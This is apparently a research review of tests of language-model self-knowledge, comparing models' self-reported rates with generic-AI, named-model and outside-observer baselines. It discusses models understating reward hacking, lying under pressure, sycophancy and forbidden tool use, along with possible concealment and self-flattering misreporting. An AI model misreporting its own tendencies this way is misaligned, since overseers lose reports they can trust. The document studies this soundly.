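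A test of self-knowledge needs a model to forecast what it will do, but a model that answers 0% may be honestly stating what it is disposed to endorse. That answer can be a bad forecast, just as someone determined never to check her phone while driving may truthfully give "never" as her policy even though her phone records show that she does it twice a month. For harmful behaviours, 0% is also the more flattering answer.

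Most self-reports are 0, even though the prompt asks for a number out of 100. Discouraging zeros and mentioning typical rates made the models report higher rates, but did not make them more accurate, and the correlations fell. Rewriting the question in slang, with a remark that models do this all the time, worked for Llama 4 Maverick but failed on the other models. Llama 4 Maverick gave nonzero rates in 9 of 23 PropensityBench conditions, and its predictions correlated with its behaviour at about +0.47.

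In a forced choice, the model says in which of two situations it would be more likely to take the action, instead of stating a rate. From descriptions alone, this method scored +0.22, compared with +0.04 for self-reports and +0.16 for the generic question. Much of the gap between +0.04 and +0.16 may come from the form of the answer, so it is not good evidence that models know less about themselves than about other assistants. The forced choice is not evidence of self-knowledge either, since the results include no generic version to compare it with.

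Answers to the two questions also differ on individual items. For the item-informed version of arms C and D, the researchers compared each model's self and generic answers on about 680 items per evaluation (about 150 for PropensityBench). The correlation was 0.76 on DiscrimEval and 0.57 on exam knowledge, but only 0.25 on reward hacking, 0.20 on sycophancy and 0.15 on PropensityBench. In 17% of the pairs, the self answer was 0 and the generic answer was not, while the reverse happened in only 3%. Averaging the items within each condition brought the two answers closer together, with a correlation of 0.59.

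If two equally accurate but fairly different predictions each contain information the other lacks, combining them should improve accuracy. In the tuning conditions, the average of the item-informed self and generic answers scored +0.31, almost the same as the +0.30 for the generic answer alone. The difference between a model's two answers also did not track how its behaviour differed from that of other models. So the self question produces different numbers, but there is no sign that the difference reflects self-knowledge.

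Removing "you" does not always make answers more graded. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgments of whether an argument would persuade them with their predictions of how a third party would respond. For the third party, all the models shifted towards predicting by default that the argument would fail. The third party was not an AI, and the comparison was with human judgments rather than the models' own behaviour, so the study did not test self-knowledge. But it suggests that researchers should check how much the answers vary under each version of a prompt instead of assuming that the generic version will produce graded estimates.

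### Which AIs the question is about

"A typical AI assistant", "a capable AI assistant" and "AI agents in general" refer to different groups, and which group is used as the reference class affects what the baseline can rule out.

Questions about a "typical" assistant and about assistants "in general" can have different correct answers, even for the same group. Suppose that in some situation 30 assistants out of 100 always leak a secret and the other 70 never do. The right answer to "how many of 100 assistants would leak it?" is 30, but the right answer to "how often would a typical assistant leak it?" is arguably 0. This can easily happen with severe misbehaviour, which some models show quite often and others never do. Blandfort and Pawar asked about the population in their main comparison and about a typical assistant in arms B and D. Arms B and E had almost the same scores, but the interval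 for the difference runs from −0.09 to +0.11, so the choice could still matter. None of their arms changed only the word "typical" or only the word "capable".

The word "capable" probably steers the model away from older and weaker chatbots, which make up much of its training text about AI. This should matter most for questions about skill. A model that bases its predictions on the chatbots of a few years ago will predict exam scores that are too low, which would affect the average error but not necessarily the correlation. The word "agent" suits a test in which the model uses tools, and "assistant" suits a conversation about a law question.

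If the reference class is too broad, the self-report can beat the baseline without drawing on any information about the individual model. A model's answers might be based only on the information that it is a large, recent chat model. They would then be more accurate than an answer about "AI systems in general", but so would the answers of any similar model with the same information. Researchers can check for this by adding a narrower question about large, recent assistants. If the self-report beats the broad baseline but ties with the narrow one, the test shows only that the model's answers reflect what kind of model it is.

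If the class of AIs in the question is too narrow, the question becomes partly about the model itself again. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) narrowed the class by changing a single phrase. In Kim's game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Players who expect their opponents to reason further ahead pick lower numbers, and if everyone reasons perfectly they all pick 0. Kim had 28 models play 50 times each against humans, against "other AI models" and against "AI models like you".

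Kim counts 21 of the models as self-aware because they adjusted their guesses to their opponents. The median guess in this group was 20 against humans and 0 against both other AIs and AIs like themselves. On average, the models guessed about 16 points lower against other AIs than against humans, but only about 1 point lower against AIs like themselves than against other AIs. Kim concludes that self-aware models consider themselves the most rational players.

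That last point does not show self-knowledge. Kim's criteria excluded any model whose median guess was higher against AIs like itself than against other AIs, so the ordering within the group is partly a result of how Kim selected it. Kim also did not check the guesses against how models of the same kind play. A model that took "like you" to mean "advanced" would answer the same way without any self-knowledge. Twelve of the 21 models already had a median of 0 against other AIs, which left little room for a difference. Still, "like you" may shift answers a little, so it is best left out of a generic baseline.

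Researchers can also define "typical" by measurement. For one of their fine-tuning experiments, Blandfort and Pawar asked a model how many more or fewer times out of 100 it would answer yes than a typical language model would. The correct answer, for example −17, was the model's measured rate minus the average rate of other models on the same questions. A model that has information only about assistants in general has no basis for determining whether its own rate is higher or lower than that average.

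## Separate a flattering answer from a better-informed one

A model's answers about itself differ from its answers about a typical assistant partly because questions about "you" tend to get more flattering numbers. To distinguish flattery from better information, researchers need to score the average level of the answers separately from their ordering (which conditions get the higher predictions).

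### Level and ordering

Suppose a model gives in to an insistent user at the following rates in four exam subjects, and its self-report is always 15 points below its generic answer.

| Subject | Measured rate | Generic answer | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 20% | 30% | 15% |
| Physics | 30% | 20% | 5% |
| History | 50% | 50% | 35% |
| Medicine | 60% | 60% | 45% |
| Average | 40% | 40% | 25% |

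The self-report is 15 points lower than the generic answer in every subject. The generic answer has the right average, so the self-report's average is 15 points too low. Both correlate with the measured rates at 0.90, because subtracting 15 from every prediction doesn't change how far each one is from the average prediction. The self-report therefore contains no information that the generic answer lacks.

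A large enough shift destroys the ordering, because rates cannot go below zero. If this model subtracted 60 points from each generic answer, stopping at zero, it would answer 0% four times and its correlation would count as 0.

Flattery can also make a self-report look well informed. On Blandfort and Pawar's reward-hacking test, generic answers based on a description were 31 points too high on average, while self-reports were only 2 points too low. A researcher who checked only the average error would conclude that the models knew themselves well. But the self-reports correlated with behaviour at only +0.02, compared with +0.25 for the generic answers, so they barely indicated where a model would hack more.

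### The shift on harmful behaviours

On six of the nine evaluations, a high rate means misbehaviour. On those six, self-reports based on a description were 15 percentage points lower than generic answers (95% confidence interval 11 to 19). When the models saw the exact items, self-reports were 9 points lower (7 to 12). On exam knowledge, where a high score reflects well on the model, self-reports were higher than generic answers.

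| Evaluation | Error of self-report | Error of generic answer | Shift, description only | Shift, exact items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −2 | +31 | −32 | −5 |
| Agentic misalignment | −33 | −17 | −17 | −15 |
| MASK (lying under pressure) | −34 | −19 | −14 | −13 |
| Sycophancy | −8 | +5 | −13 | −8 |
| PropensityBench | −42 | −35 | −6 | −11 |
| Airline, policy | −12 | −5 | −6 | −8 |
| Airline, handovers | −38 | −11 | −27 | −5 |
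| DiscrimEval | −2 | −5 | +3 | 0 |
| Exam knowledge | −8 | −15 | +7 | +2 |

All figures are in percentage points. The two error columns give the average of predicted minus measured rates when the model saw only a description. The shift is the self-report minus the generic answer, and some rows are off by a point because of rounding. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance. Still, the shift has the same sign on all six harmful behaviours and with both kinds of prompt.

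The word "you" raised the predicted exam scores, which is evidence against the explanation that it simply lowers every number. That evidence comes from only one evaluation, and with the exact items the rise was just 2 points. Blandfort and Pawar also point to DiscrimEval, which has no flattering direction and showed almost no shift. That is weaker support, because the gaps between demographic groups can be positive or negative, so a pull towards zero could leave their average unchanged.

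Flattery explains the airline handovers less well. Handing over a customer who demands something forbidden is hardly misconduct, yet models predicted it far less often for themselves than for others. Perhaps they treat a handover as failing at the job. If so, asking a model about itself shifts its answer towards what it thinks it should do, which would fit the policy answers described in the previous section.

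Another possible explanation is that the self-report concerns one agent and the generic question concerns 100. *Predicting Persons' Versus a Person's Goodness* (Critcher and Dunning, 2013) asked Yale undergraduates about academic honesty. On average, the undergraduates gave a randomly chosen student a 62% chance of being honest, but estimated that only 48% of students were. However, Critcher and Dunning's theory predicts this gap mainly for good deeds, and the models' shift is on bad ones. Also, in the wording experiment, models answered 0 about as often for a single typical assistant as for 100 agents, and more often only for "you".

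Blandfort and Pawar recommend the item-informed generic question as the best-calibrated way to ask. It removes most of the average understatement, with a mean error of −0.02 instead of −0.09. But ignoring the direction of the errors, the generic answers miss by 0.24 on average and the self-predictions by 0.23. A developer who asks the generic question will get less flattering answers, but typically not more accurate ones.

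### Self-favouring in people and models

People also expect to behave better than their peers. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, asked whether such people are too generous about themselves or too cynical about everyone else. Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, describes a study in which students expected 56% of their peers to buy a daffodil for a cancer charity, and 83% said they would buy one themselves. Only 43% did. In a laboratory game, players expected 64% of others to cooperate with their partner, and 84% said they would cooperate themselves, but 61% did. In both cases, people's predictions about themselves were less accurate than their predictions about others. Epley and Dunning think this is partly because people are unwilling to use base rates when predicting their own behaviour, though they readily use them for others.

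Self-predictions can also fail to show which condition has the higher rate. Dunning describes a study in which students imagined someone spilling a box of jigsaw pieces. They put their own chance of helping at about 90%, whether they were alone or in a group of three. They expected 72% of other people to help when alone and 50% to help in a group. The actual rates were 50% and 23%. The students understood that being in a group makes people less likely to help, but they did not apply this to themselves. Their flat self-predictions resemble those of a model that answers 0% in every condition.

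When a person or model predicts different behaviour for itself than for others, only measured behaviour can show which prediction is more accurate. Urban (2024), in *Published in JESP*, summarises two experiments by Simen Bø and Hallgeir Sjåstad in which people cheated much less on a maths task than forecasters had predicted for themselves. The forecasters were too pessimistic about themselves, even though they expected others to cheat more. This pessimism did not appear on a second cheating task.

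The human gap may also be larger for bad conduct than for good. In research by Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley, described in Chicago Booth's *Holier Than Thou?*, people thought they were less likely than others to steal a waiter's tip, but no more likely to return a lost wallet. It is unclear whether models show the same difference, because none of the nine evaluations measures a good deed.

Several studies have compared models' descriptions of themselves with other evidence, without asking a generic question. Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, had 24 models rate their own altruism and then choose between helping themselves and helping others. Self-ratings averaged 77.5%, and the rate of altruistic choices averaged 65.6%. The 12-point gap is hard to interpret because the self-rating is a rescaled answer on a seven-point scale, while the choice rate is a frequency.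 The correlation across models avoids this problem, but at +0.36 (−0.04 to +0.66) it is too uncertain to show whether the models that claimed more altruism also chose it more often.

If all models flatter themselves equally, scoring each one relative to the others removes the flattery. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) does this, and for nine of the models it compares the self-descriptions with ratings by people. The two were unrelated or inversely related on every trait except verbosity. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it the most guarded of the nine. Nine models are too few for precise correlations, but the results show no sign that self-descriptions rank the models accurately once the shared bias is removed.

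A model can favour itself even when it is wrong about which model it is. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked GPT-4o to pair pleasant and unpleasant words with "GPT" or "Gemini". With no information about its identity, it showed no preference. When the researchers told it that it was ChatGPT, 94% of its pairings favoured GPT, compared with 0.2% when they told it that it was Gemini. The same model answered each time, so knowledge of its own qualities cannot explain the preference. Pairing words is very different from predicting behaviour, but the result suggests that asking a model about "you" could make its answer more flattering, whatever the model is actually like.

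### Explicit and deniable questions

If models understate their misbehaviour because they misunderstand the question, a fuller explanation should help. Blandfort and Pawar expanded the self-report prompt to explain how each test works, without showing any test items. For reward hacking, the explanation made clear that the behaviour was picking a wrong answer for points. The average rate that models predicted for themselves then fell from 0.75 to 0.00 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and from 0.44 to 0.08 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. On PropensityBench, five of the six models tested still answered 0 in every condition after reading a full description of the pressure they would face. The explanation improved the ordering only on exam knowledge, where models had no misbehaviour to admit.

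The researchers conclude that explicit wording deepens denial. Some of the fall on reward hacking may instead occur because picking the option with the most points sounds reasonable until one learns that it is wrong. Generic answers, which predict what other assistants would do, also fell on this test, from 31 points too high with a description to 16 points too low with the full explanation and the exact items. The drop in the self-reports therefore cannot all be self-flattery.

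Survey researchers use list experiments to let people admit to a sensitive behaviour without identifying it. One group sees a list of harmless behaviours, another sees the same list with the sensitive one added, and respondents say only how many apply to them. If the average count is 1.8 for the first list and 2.1 for the second, about 30% of people must have counted the sensitive behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with six models on four evaluations, using 100 runs for each condition. The correlation between the estimates and the models' behaviour was 0.00 (−0.09 to +0.10). Promising anonymity did not help either.

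The researchers had more success with randomised response, a technique in which chance sometimes dictates the answer, so that no single answer is an admission. It reached +0.47 on sycophancy, but for only one model. The researchers relied on how often the model gave the deniable answer, and they had to learn from other conditions whether to read its answers directly or in reverse. The slang prompt also worked for only one model, Llama 4 Maverick, and its success may be partly due to luck because the researchers tried several wordings on the tuning conditions.

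These techniques may fail because models do not respond to deniability as people do. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) asked people and eleven models to judge invented individuals from short descriptions that varied nationality, religion, employment and other attributes at once. People are usually more candid in this format because they cannot easily tell which attribute is being studied. The human respondents rated people from mainly Muslim countries as more socially distant, while some models rated Syrians as closer than Poles. The models still showed bias against marginalised groups on less explicit tests. Mentioning a disadvantaged group seems to have been enough to trigger the socially approved answer, however indirect the question was.

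Removing the flattering option works better. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, had nine models answer a personality questionnaire as 50 invented characters, once honestly and once to make a good impression. On ordinary rating scales, the instruction to make a good impression significantly shifted scores in the desirable direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait. When the models instead had to choose between two equally desirable statements, only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant, but the answers matched the characters' assigned personalities somewhat less well. The forced choice in Blandfort and Pawar works similarly, because both situations involve the same misbehaviour and the model cannot deny it in both. This may be why it predicted behaviour better than a stated rate did.

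### Ignorance or withholding

A model that denies a tendency may still know about it and withhold it. On PropensityBench, models' generic answers show that they can tell which items are likely to lead an assistant to use the forbidden tool, but they hardly use this information when the question is about themselves. This information is about assistants in general. To reveal hidden self-knowledge, a way of asking would have to recover something that the generic question does not, and none of the methods did so across models.

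If withholding were the whole explanation, self-knowledge should appear where models have no reason to hide it. DiscrimEval is the best test of this, because models differ a lot on it and asking a model about itself does not shift the overall level of its answers. The self and generic answers still did equally well. This result is not decisive, because developers train models to be careful about demographic bias, as the results of Weeber and colleagues suggest.

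Some models consistently rated themselves firmest in the subjects where they gave way most. This could be a sign of concealment, because a consistently reversed answer contains as much information as a correct one. When Blandfort and Pawar used other conditions to decide whether to reverse each model's answers, the correlation for the item-informed forced choice rose from +0.23 to +0.35. But the same correction raised the correlation for generic answers from +0.13 to +0.18, so a mistaken belief about which subjects make assistants give way could produce the same pattern.

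Models also understate their tendencies by nearly the same amount. On PropensityBench, in the tuning conditions, a model's self-reports were 32 points too low on average, and so were other models' self-reports when scored against its behaviour. Shared training in how an assistant ought to answer would explain this more simply than each model concealing its own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their experiments cannot fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting. A model that concealed its tendencies under every wording would give the same answers as one with no information about them.

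## Ask about another model by name

A model with information only about how AI assistants usually behave could answer the generic-AI question well, but it could not identify how it differs from another specific model. To test for this ability, researchers ask it how often a named model, such as GPT-5.4-nano, would give in to an insistent user, and compare the answer with its prediction for itself.

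### Reading a grid of predictors and subjects

Results from a single pair of models are hard to interpret, because one model may be easier to predict or better at forecasting. Researchers can address both problems by asking every model about every model by name, including itself. They arrange the results in a grid, with a row for each predictor and a column for each named model. Each cell holds the correlation between the predictor's answers and the named model's measured behaviour. In the diagonal cells, from top left to bottom right, the predictor and the named model are the same.

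A good forecaster has high scores along its whole row, and a predictable model has high scores down its whole column. Every row and every column has exactly one diagonal cell, so these differences largely cancel in a simple subtraction:

self-advantage = average of the diagonal cells − average of the other cells

Suppose Llama scores 0.5 when predicting itself and 0.3 when predicting Qwen, while Qwen scores 0.5 when predicting Llama and 0.3 when predicting itself. The self-prediction scores and the cross-prediction scores both average 0.4. Llama is easier to predict than Qwen, which explains the gap between Llama's two scores that might otherwise suggest self-knowledge.

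Blandfort and Pawar built a grid from their six smaller models. The table below gives the results for exam knowledge when the models saw only a description of the situation, scored over the 34 exam subjects in the tuning conditions. The first column of numbers is the diagonal of the grid, and the other two are averages of the remaining cells.

| Model | Its prediction of itself | The other five models' predictions of it (average) | Its predictions of the other five (average) |
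|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.31 | +0.08 | +0.21 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | +0.30 | +0.26 | +0.18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +0.17 | +0.17 | +0.16 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.07 | +0.39 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | +0.07 | +0.13 | +0.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +0.05 | −0.13 | +0.15 |

The diagonal averages +0.16 and the other cells average +0.15, so the models predicted themselves about as well as they predicted each other. All five other models predicted Llama-3.3-70B better than it predicted itself, but Llama 4 Maverick predicted itself much better than the others predicted it on average.

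Neither case supports a strong conclusion. A correlation over 34 subjects has a standard error of about 0.17 when the true value is near zero, and the average of six such correlations still has a standard error of about 0.07, so the grid could easily miss a true self-advantage of 0.1.

The names did change the answers. Models score low on much the same exam subjects, so a predictor that ignored the name would have scored fairly similarly in every column. Llama-3.3-70B instead scored +0.45 on GPT-5.4-nano and −0.52 on Gemini. Its training ended before any of the other five models came out, so its answers must have been guesses, perhaps based on each family's reputation or on words like "nano" and "Flash".

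Exam knowledge is also a poor test of self-knowledge, since only about 4% of the reliable variation in it is specific to a model. The other two evaluations in this grid were even less useful. On sycophancy, the predictions hardly varied between conditions and did not track any model's behaviour. On PropensityBench, all six models said that none of the named models would use the forbidden tool.

Those denials covered competitors' models too, which is hard to explain as a model protecting its own image. But the questions that named a model kept the first-person wording of the self-report, which may have triggered the denials. The same models gave graded answers about capable AI agents in general.

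Blandfort and Pawar also put the description-only questions to Claude Sonnet 4, which was not one of the six models. It gave graded answers on PropensityBench, and its answers about the most typical of the six correlated with that model's behaviour at +0.83. But its predictions for different names were often very similar, with correlations of up to +0.82 between them. Across four evaluations, the fit of its answers to the named model ranged from 0.03 worse to 0.05 better than their fit to the other models. Its answers therefore seem to reflect a good deal of information about assistants and the tests, but very little about the particular models.

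### Projection and the answerer's signature

The grid for exam knowledge was very different when the models could read the exact items. The diagonal averaged +0.41 and the other cells averaged +0.21, which would be a large self-advantage.

Blandfort and Pawar then scored each model's answers about other models against the answering model's own behaviour. For example, if Llama predicted how Qwen would do on each exam subject, they compared the prediction with Llama's results. On average, answers about another model correlated at +0.28 with the answering model's own behaviour and at +0.21 with the behaviour of the model they were asked about. The researchers call this trace of the answering model an answerer signature.

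It probably comes from projection, in which a model answers a question about others based on how it would do itself. To judge whether Qwen will get a chemistry question right, Llama has to read the question and may work out an answer. If the question is hard for Llama, Llama predicts that Qwen will fail. People do much the same when they read a crossword clue and guess whether a friend will solve it.

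Scoring the answers against both models helps to distinguish projection from recitation and from real knowledge of the differences between models:

| How model A produces its answers | A's answers about itself | A's answers about B |
|---|---|---|
| Recites general knowledge of assistants | Fit A and B about equally | Fit A and B about equally |
| Projects from its own response | Fit A better | Fit A better |
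| Knows how A and B differ | Fit A better | Fit B better |

These patterns hold only on average over a full grid, because in a single pair one of the models may simply be more predictable.

On exam knowledge, answers about the answerer's own name score +0.41 against its own behaviour, and answers about another name score +0.28. Projection therefore leaves 0.13 of the original gap of 0.20 unexplained, which does not quite support Blandfort and Pawar's claim that the answerer signature accounts for most of the apparent self-advantage.

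The remaining 0.13 is probably not self-knowledge either. In the same tuning conditions, the ordinary item-informed question about "you" scored +0.38 on exam knowledge, and the generic-AI question scored +0.37. The comparison is rough because these figures come from separate runs, but using a model's own name seems to have helped very little compared with using no name. Using another model's name probably made the answers worse predictions of the model giving them. This would happen if a model started from its own reading of the item and then adjusted for what it believed about Qwen.

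Projection can explain nearly all of the PropensityBench result. The diagonal averaged +0.27, and answers about other models fitted the answerer's own behaviour at +0.25. In the tuning conditions, models' self-reports seemed to fit their own behaviour especially well on two evaluations, exam knowledge and PropensityBench, but that advantage disappeared in the test conditions.

### What a tie can hide

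If a model projects, its answers about itself and about Qwen will contain the same information, so equal scores can hide self-knowledge, as they could with the generic-AI question. One way to reveal this is to score the model's answers about Qwen against the model's own behavior. Another is to pick items on which the two models behave differently. If Llama and Qwen get the same questions wrong, Llama can predict Qwen perfectly by predicting itself. On questions that only one of them gets right, projection will make Llama's predictions about Qwen wrong, and a model that could distinguish Qwen's behavior from its own would do better.

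Researchers can also withhold the items so that the model can't try them. This is a good reason to take the description-only tie of +0.16 and +0.15 seriously despite its noise. A model could still project from a general belief about itself, such as "I am weak at law", but its answers would reflect self-knowledge only if that belief were accurate.

In another grid, Blandfort and Pawar gave the models records of measured behavior instead of items. Each record showed one named model's rates in some conditions, and the predictor had to predict that model's rates in others. All six models read all six records, on five evaluations. Every predictor got the same record for a given model, so a model with private information about itself should have had an advantage in predicting its own rates.

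Models scored no better on their own records, averaging +0.24 on those and +0.25 on the others. To remove differences in skill, the researchers also subtracted each reader's average score on other models' records from its score on its own. The difference was zero overall and between −0.06 and +0.02 on every evaluation. Projection is a less likely explanation for this tie, because the reader can use the record to predict another model directly, without consulting itself.

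### Whether a model knows its own name

The diagonal of a named grid can measure self-knowledge only if the model recognises its own name. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which AI model they thought they were, and let them give several guesses with a probability for each. He left out the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation, because in ordinary chat products it contains the model's name.

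The models could generally identify their family (such as Claude or ChatGPT), but not their tier (such as Haiku, Sonnet or Opus) or version (such as Opus 5 or Opus 5.5). Variengien presents these as quick experimental results, but they fit the fact that most of a model's training text predates its release and cannot describe it.

Some models also get the family wrong. *Some models don’t identify with their official name* reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 claimed to be Claude and that Qwen3.5 Plus claimed to come from Google. When the questioner suggested the correct name, Qwen accepted it at once, while Kimi expressed doubt but said it had no firm proof of being Claude. Qwen might have accepted a wrong name just as readily, so its quick agreement doesn't show that it recognised the right one.

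Researchers who plan to use names should therefore test recognition first. *who do llms self identify as* has a sensible design for this. It asks each model short questions such as "Who are you?" in eight languages, and also asks "Are you X?" about ten well-known assistants, leaving out the model's own family. It includes three invented names, among them Meridian-4 and Solace, to check whether the model will say yes to any name.

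The test also checks for hidden system prompts, which companies that host models sometimes add. If a company reports that a message containing only "hi" used far more than about ten tokens, it has probably added its own text, which may include a name.

Models also do badly at recognising their own writing, though that is a different skill. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to tell their own text from text by other models. The models rarely did better than chance, and they tended to credit good writing to GPT and Claude. So naming a famous model in a question may lead the model answering to assume high quality, which would affect predictions about exam scores in particular.

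A model that does not know its version may not know how capable it is either. Variengien asked models to estimate their own score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, and the much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates. Recent models generally underestimated their scores. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, 2025) also concludes that current AI agents are limited by their lack of awareness of their own capabilities.

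Variengien let the models test themselves, with free access to the web and to tools for running code, but they barely revised their estimates. Most of the revisions came from models working out when their training data ended and inferring that they were released after that date. This inference is reasonable, but an outsider who knew the date could make it too. Variengien suggests that models may base their view of themselves more on text about earlier models than on their own behaviour.

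### "You" and the model's name are different questions

To answer a question about "Claude Haiku 5.5" from self-knowledge, Haiku 5.5 must also recognise the name as its own, which a question about "you" does not require. If it does not recognise the name, the questions on the diagonal of the grid are in effect about an unfamiliar model, and a low score there does not measure its self-knowledge.

The six models may not have recognised their names, which weakens the null result from the description-only grid. In that case, they could have had self-knowledge and still scored +0.16 on the diagonal. With the exact items, using the name instead of "you" does not seem to have hurt the results on exam knowledge, but projection would produce the same result even in a model that did not know its name.

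The simplest remedy is to ask the model the same questions about "you", about itself by name and about a peer model by name. If its answers about "you" are the most accurate, the model may have self-knowledge that it fails to connect with its name, though the wording could also explain the difference. If its answers about its own name are the most accurate, the model is probably drawing on its public reputation.

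Telling the model its name in the system prompt would solve the recognition problem, but it would also encourage the model to repeat that reputation. In the grid where models read behavioural records, adding the name and a short explanation changed very little. Predictions from a model's own record were 0.01 worse with these additions and improved in only 13 of 30 cases. However, these models could see measured rates, so they had little need to rely on a reputation.

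A false name would be a stricter test. Researchers could tell Llama that it is Qwen and ask what "you" would do. If the answers shift towards what people say about Qwen, the model is reciting. If the answers still match Llama's behaviour, they probably draw on something in the model itself. Lehr and colleagues used false identities this way to study self-preference, but not predictions of behaviour.

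Researchers would have to measure the behaviour again under the false name. *The Artificial Self* reports that telling an AI to identify with something different, such as its persona or its whole model family, can change how it acts as much as giving it different goals does. "You" is also ambiguous, because a model might take it to mean the character in this conversation, the trained network, or every model called Claude, and these could behave differently.

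### Thoughts planted in another speaker

Researchers also use another model as a control when they test whether a model can report its current internal state. In activation injection, they measure the difference between a model's internal activity on text about a concept and on neutral text, then add that difference to the model's internal states while it processes an unrelated prompt.

Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B in this way. Qwen often reported an injected thought even when the question was about another AI model (see the section on the generic-AI question).

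A simpler check had missed this problem. The researchers asked 20 plain questions with obvious answers, such as whether Australia is larger than Asia, and injection rarely changed a no to a yes. But when they copied the format of the main experiment, telling Qwen that something would happen on half of the trials, it answered yes to some strange questions. With a strong injection at layer 30, it answered 29% of the time that it felt it had hands. It also answered, in 16.3% of its coherent responses, that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

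Qwen agreed with these claims less often than it reported an injected thought in itself at the same layer, so a tendency to say yes does not explain all of its reports. A question about another model is a closer control because it keeps both the topic and the format the same.

The gap between self and other at the early layers largely disappeared once the prompts about Qwen were as long as the control. Lederman and Mahowald wrote three of these long prompts. One presented the quoted conversation as Qwen's own, another asked whether Qwen believed that a thought had been injected into it, and another told it to answer from its "current internals". The large gap therefore did not come from changing which model the prompt asked about. The long prompts also replaced a live question with a transcript for Qwen to judge, so the experiments do not show whether the length or the transcript removed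 most of the gap.

The short control, with the second speaker called Chat, left a smaller gap. Its prompt includes the phrases "you, Qwen" and "you, Chat", and a statement that the researcher will inject thoughts into Chat's network. Chat replies "Ok" under a speaker label outside Qwen's normal chat format. Lederman and Mahowald count the remaining gap as some support for direct access to internal states, but they have become less confident because of the unusual speaker and the sensitivity to wording.

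Projection is another difficulty. Lederman and Mahowald treat yes answers about another model as a bias, because Qwen has no evidence about that model. But the injection is in Qwen, and if Qwen detected something odd in its own processing, the prompt would only let it attribute this to Chat. A yes about Chat could then be a correct detection attributed to the wrong model, and subtracting those answers would remove some of the introspection that the experiment is meant to measure. It might be fairer to tell Qwen that the thought could be in Qwen, in Chat or in neither, and ask which.

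A model asked what an injected thought is about can name the right concept without having detected anything. Injecting the pattern for bread, for example, makes the model more likely to talk about bread. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model can detect that something unusual has happened without detecting what it is.

Later work has weakened the case for introspection. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, repeated a year of injection experiments on a wide range of models and tested explanations that do not involve introspection. He calls the results "fairly messy" and thinks these explanations account for much of what looks like introspection. The most plausible candidates for real introspection are models on which only their developers can run such experiments, and Shiller argues that those developers now need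 to show that their models are different.

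## Compare with predictions by other models

The generic-AI and named-model questions are about other systems, but the target model still answers them, so its self-knowledge can affect the baseline. An outside observer avoids this problem. For example, if Qwen predicts how often Llama will give in to an insistent user, Qwen has no access to Llama's internals. The easiest observer to use is a language model with no training on the target's behaviour, since researchers only have to ask it the same question.

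### Equal evidence and unequal ability

The observer needs the same evidence as the model it predicts. If Llama is given the exact law question while Qwen is told only that the subject is law, Llama may predict better just because it has evidence of how hard the question is. Giving the observer more evidence than Llama can hide Llama's self-knowledge. An observer given Llama's measured rates in other subjects has information that Llama may lack, so it could predict more accurately even if Llama's self-knowledge is fairly good.

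A model explaining a decision may still be able to see its private reasoning, and a model judging its last reply can reread that reply. Observers often lack this easily overlooked evidence. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) lists only one earlier introspection study, the temperature study by Song and colleagues, in which an independent observer reads the model's visible output.

Two models given the same evidence may not use it equally well. *Generalized Correctness Models* found that Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did, but only when the models could see each answer, which Qwen could check using its greater knowledge. When the researchers hid the answers, the two models were about equally good at predicting Llama's correctness and also Qwen's, so neither showed an advantage in predicting its own. Both models had been fine-tuned for the task, but the researchers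 found similar trends without training.

A weak observer causes the opposite error, because the target can beat it just by reading more carefully. Using every model as both observer and target, as in the grid of named models, protects against both errors.

### Score one model's self-report against another's behaviour

Researchers can reuse a model's self-report as an observer's prediction about another model. For example, they can score Qwen's answer about how often Qwen would give in against Llama's behaviour. If self-reports contain self-knowledge, each one should match the behaviour of the model that gave it more closely than any other model's.

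Blandfort and Pawar averaged the item-informed answers that the other models gave about themselves and used the average to predict the target's behaviour. The average correlated with that behaviour at +0.35, compared with +0.24 for the target's own answers. It did much better on reward hacking (+0.53 against +0.29), PropensityBench (+0.28 against +0.06) and exam knowledge (+0.62 against +0.43).

These figures make outsiders look better informed than they are, because averaging cancels some of their separate errors. If *k* models' answers each correlate with the target's behaviour at *r* and with one another at *q*, and vary by similar amounts, then:

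correlation of the average = r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)q))

With *k* = 10 models, *r* = 0.25 and *q* = 0.5, the average correlates at 0.34, even though no single answer correlates above 0.25. The values of *k* and *r* are realistic here and *q* is a guess, but averaging alone could plausibly produce most of the lead.

For three of the twelve entries, the model's own answers predict it better than the average of the other models' answers does: Llama-3.3-70B (+0.35 against +0.23), Qwen3.7-Plus (+0.26 against +0.18) and Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning (+0.35 against +0.26). That average also predicts these three less well than it predicts the typical entry, so the gap may reflect how unusual these models are rather than self-knowledge.

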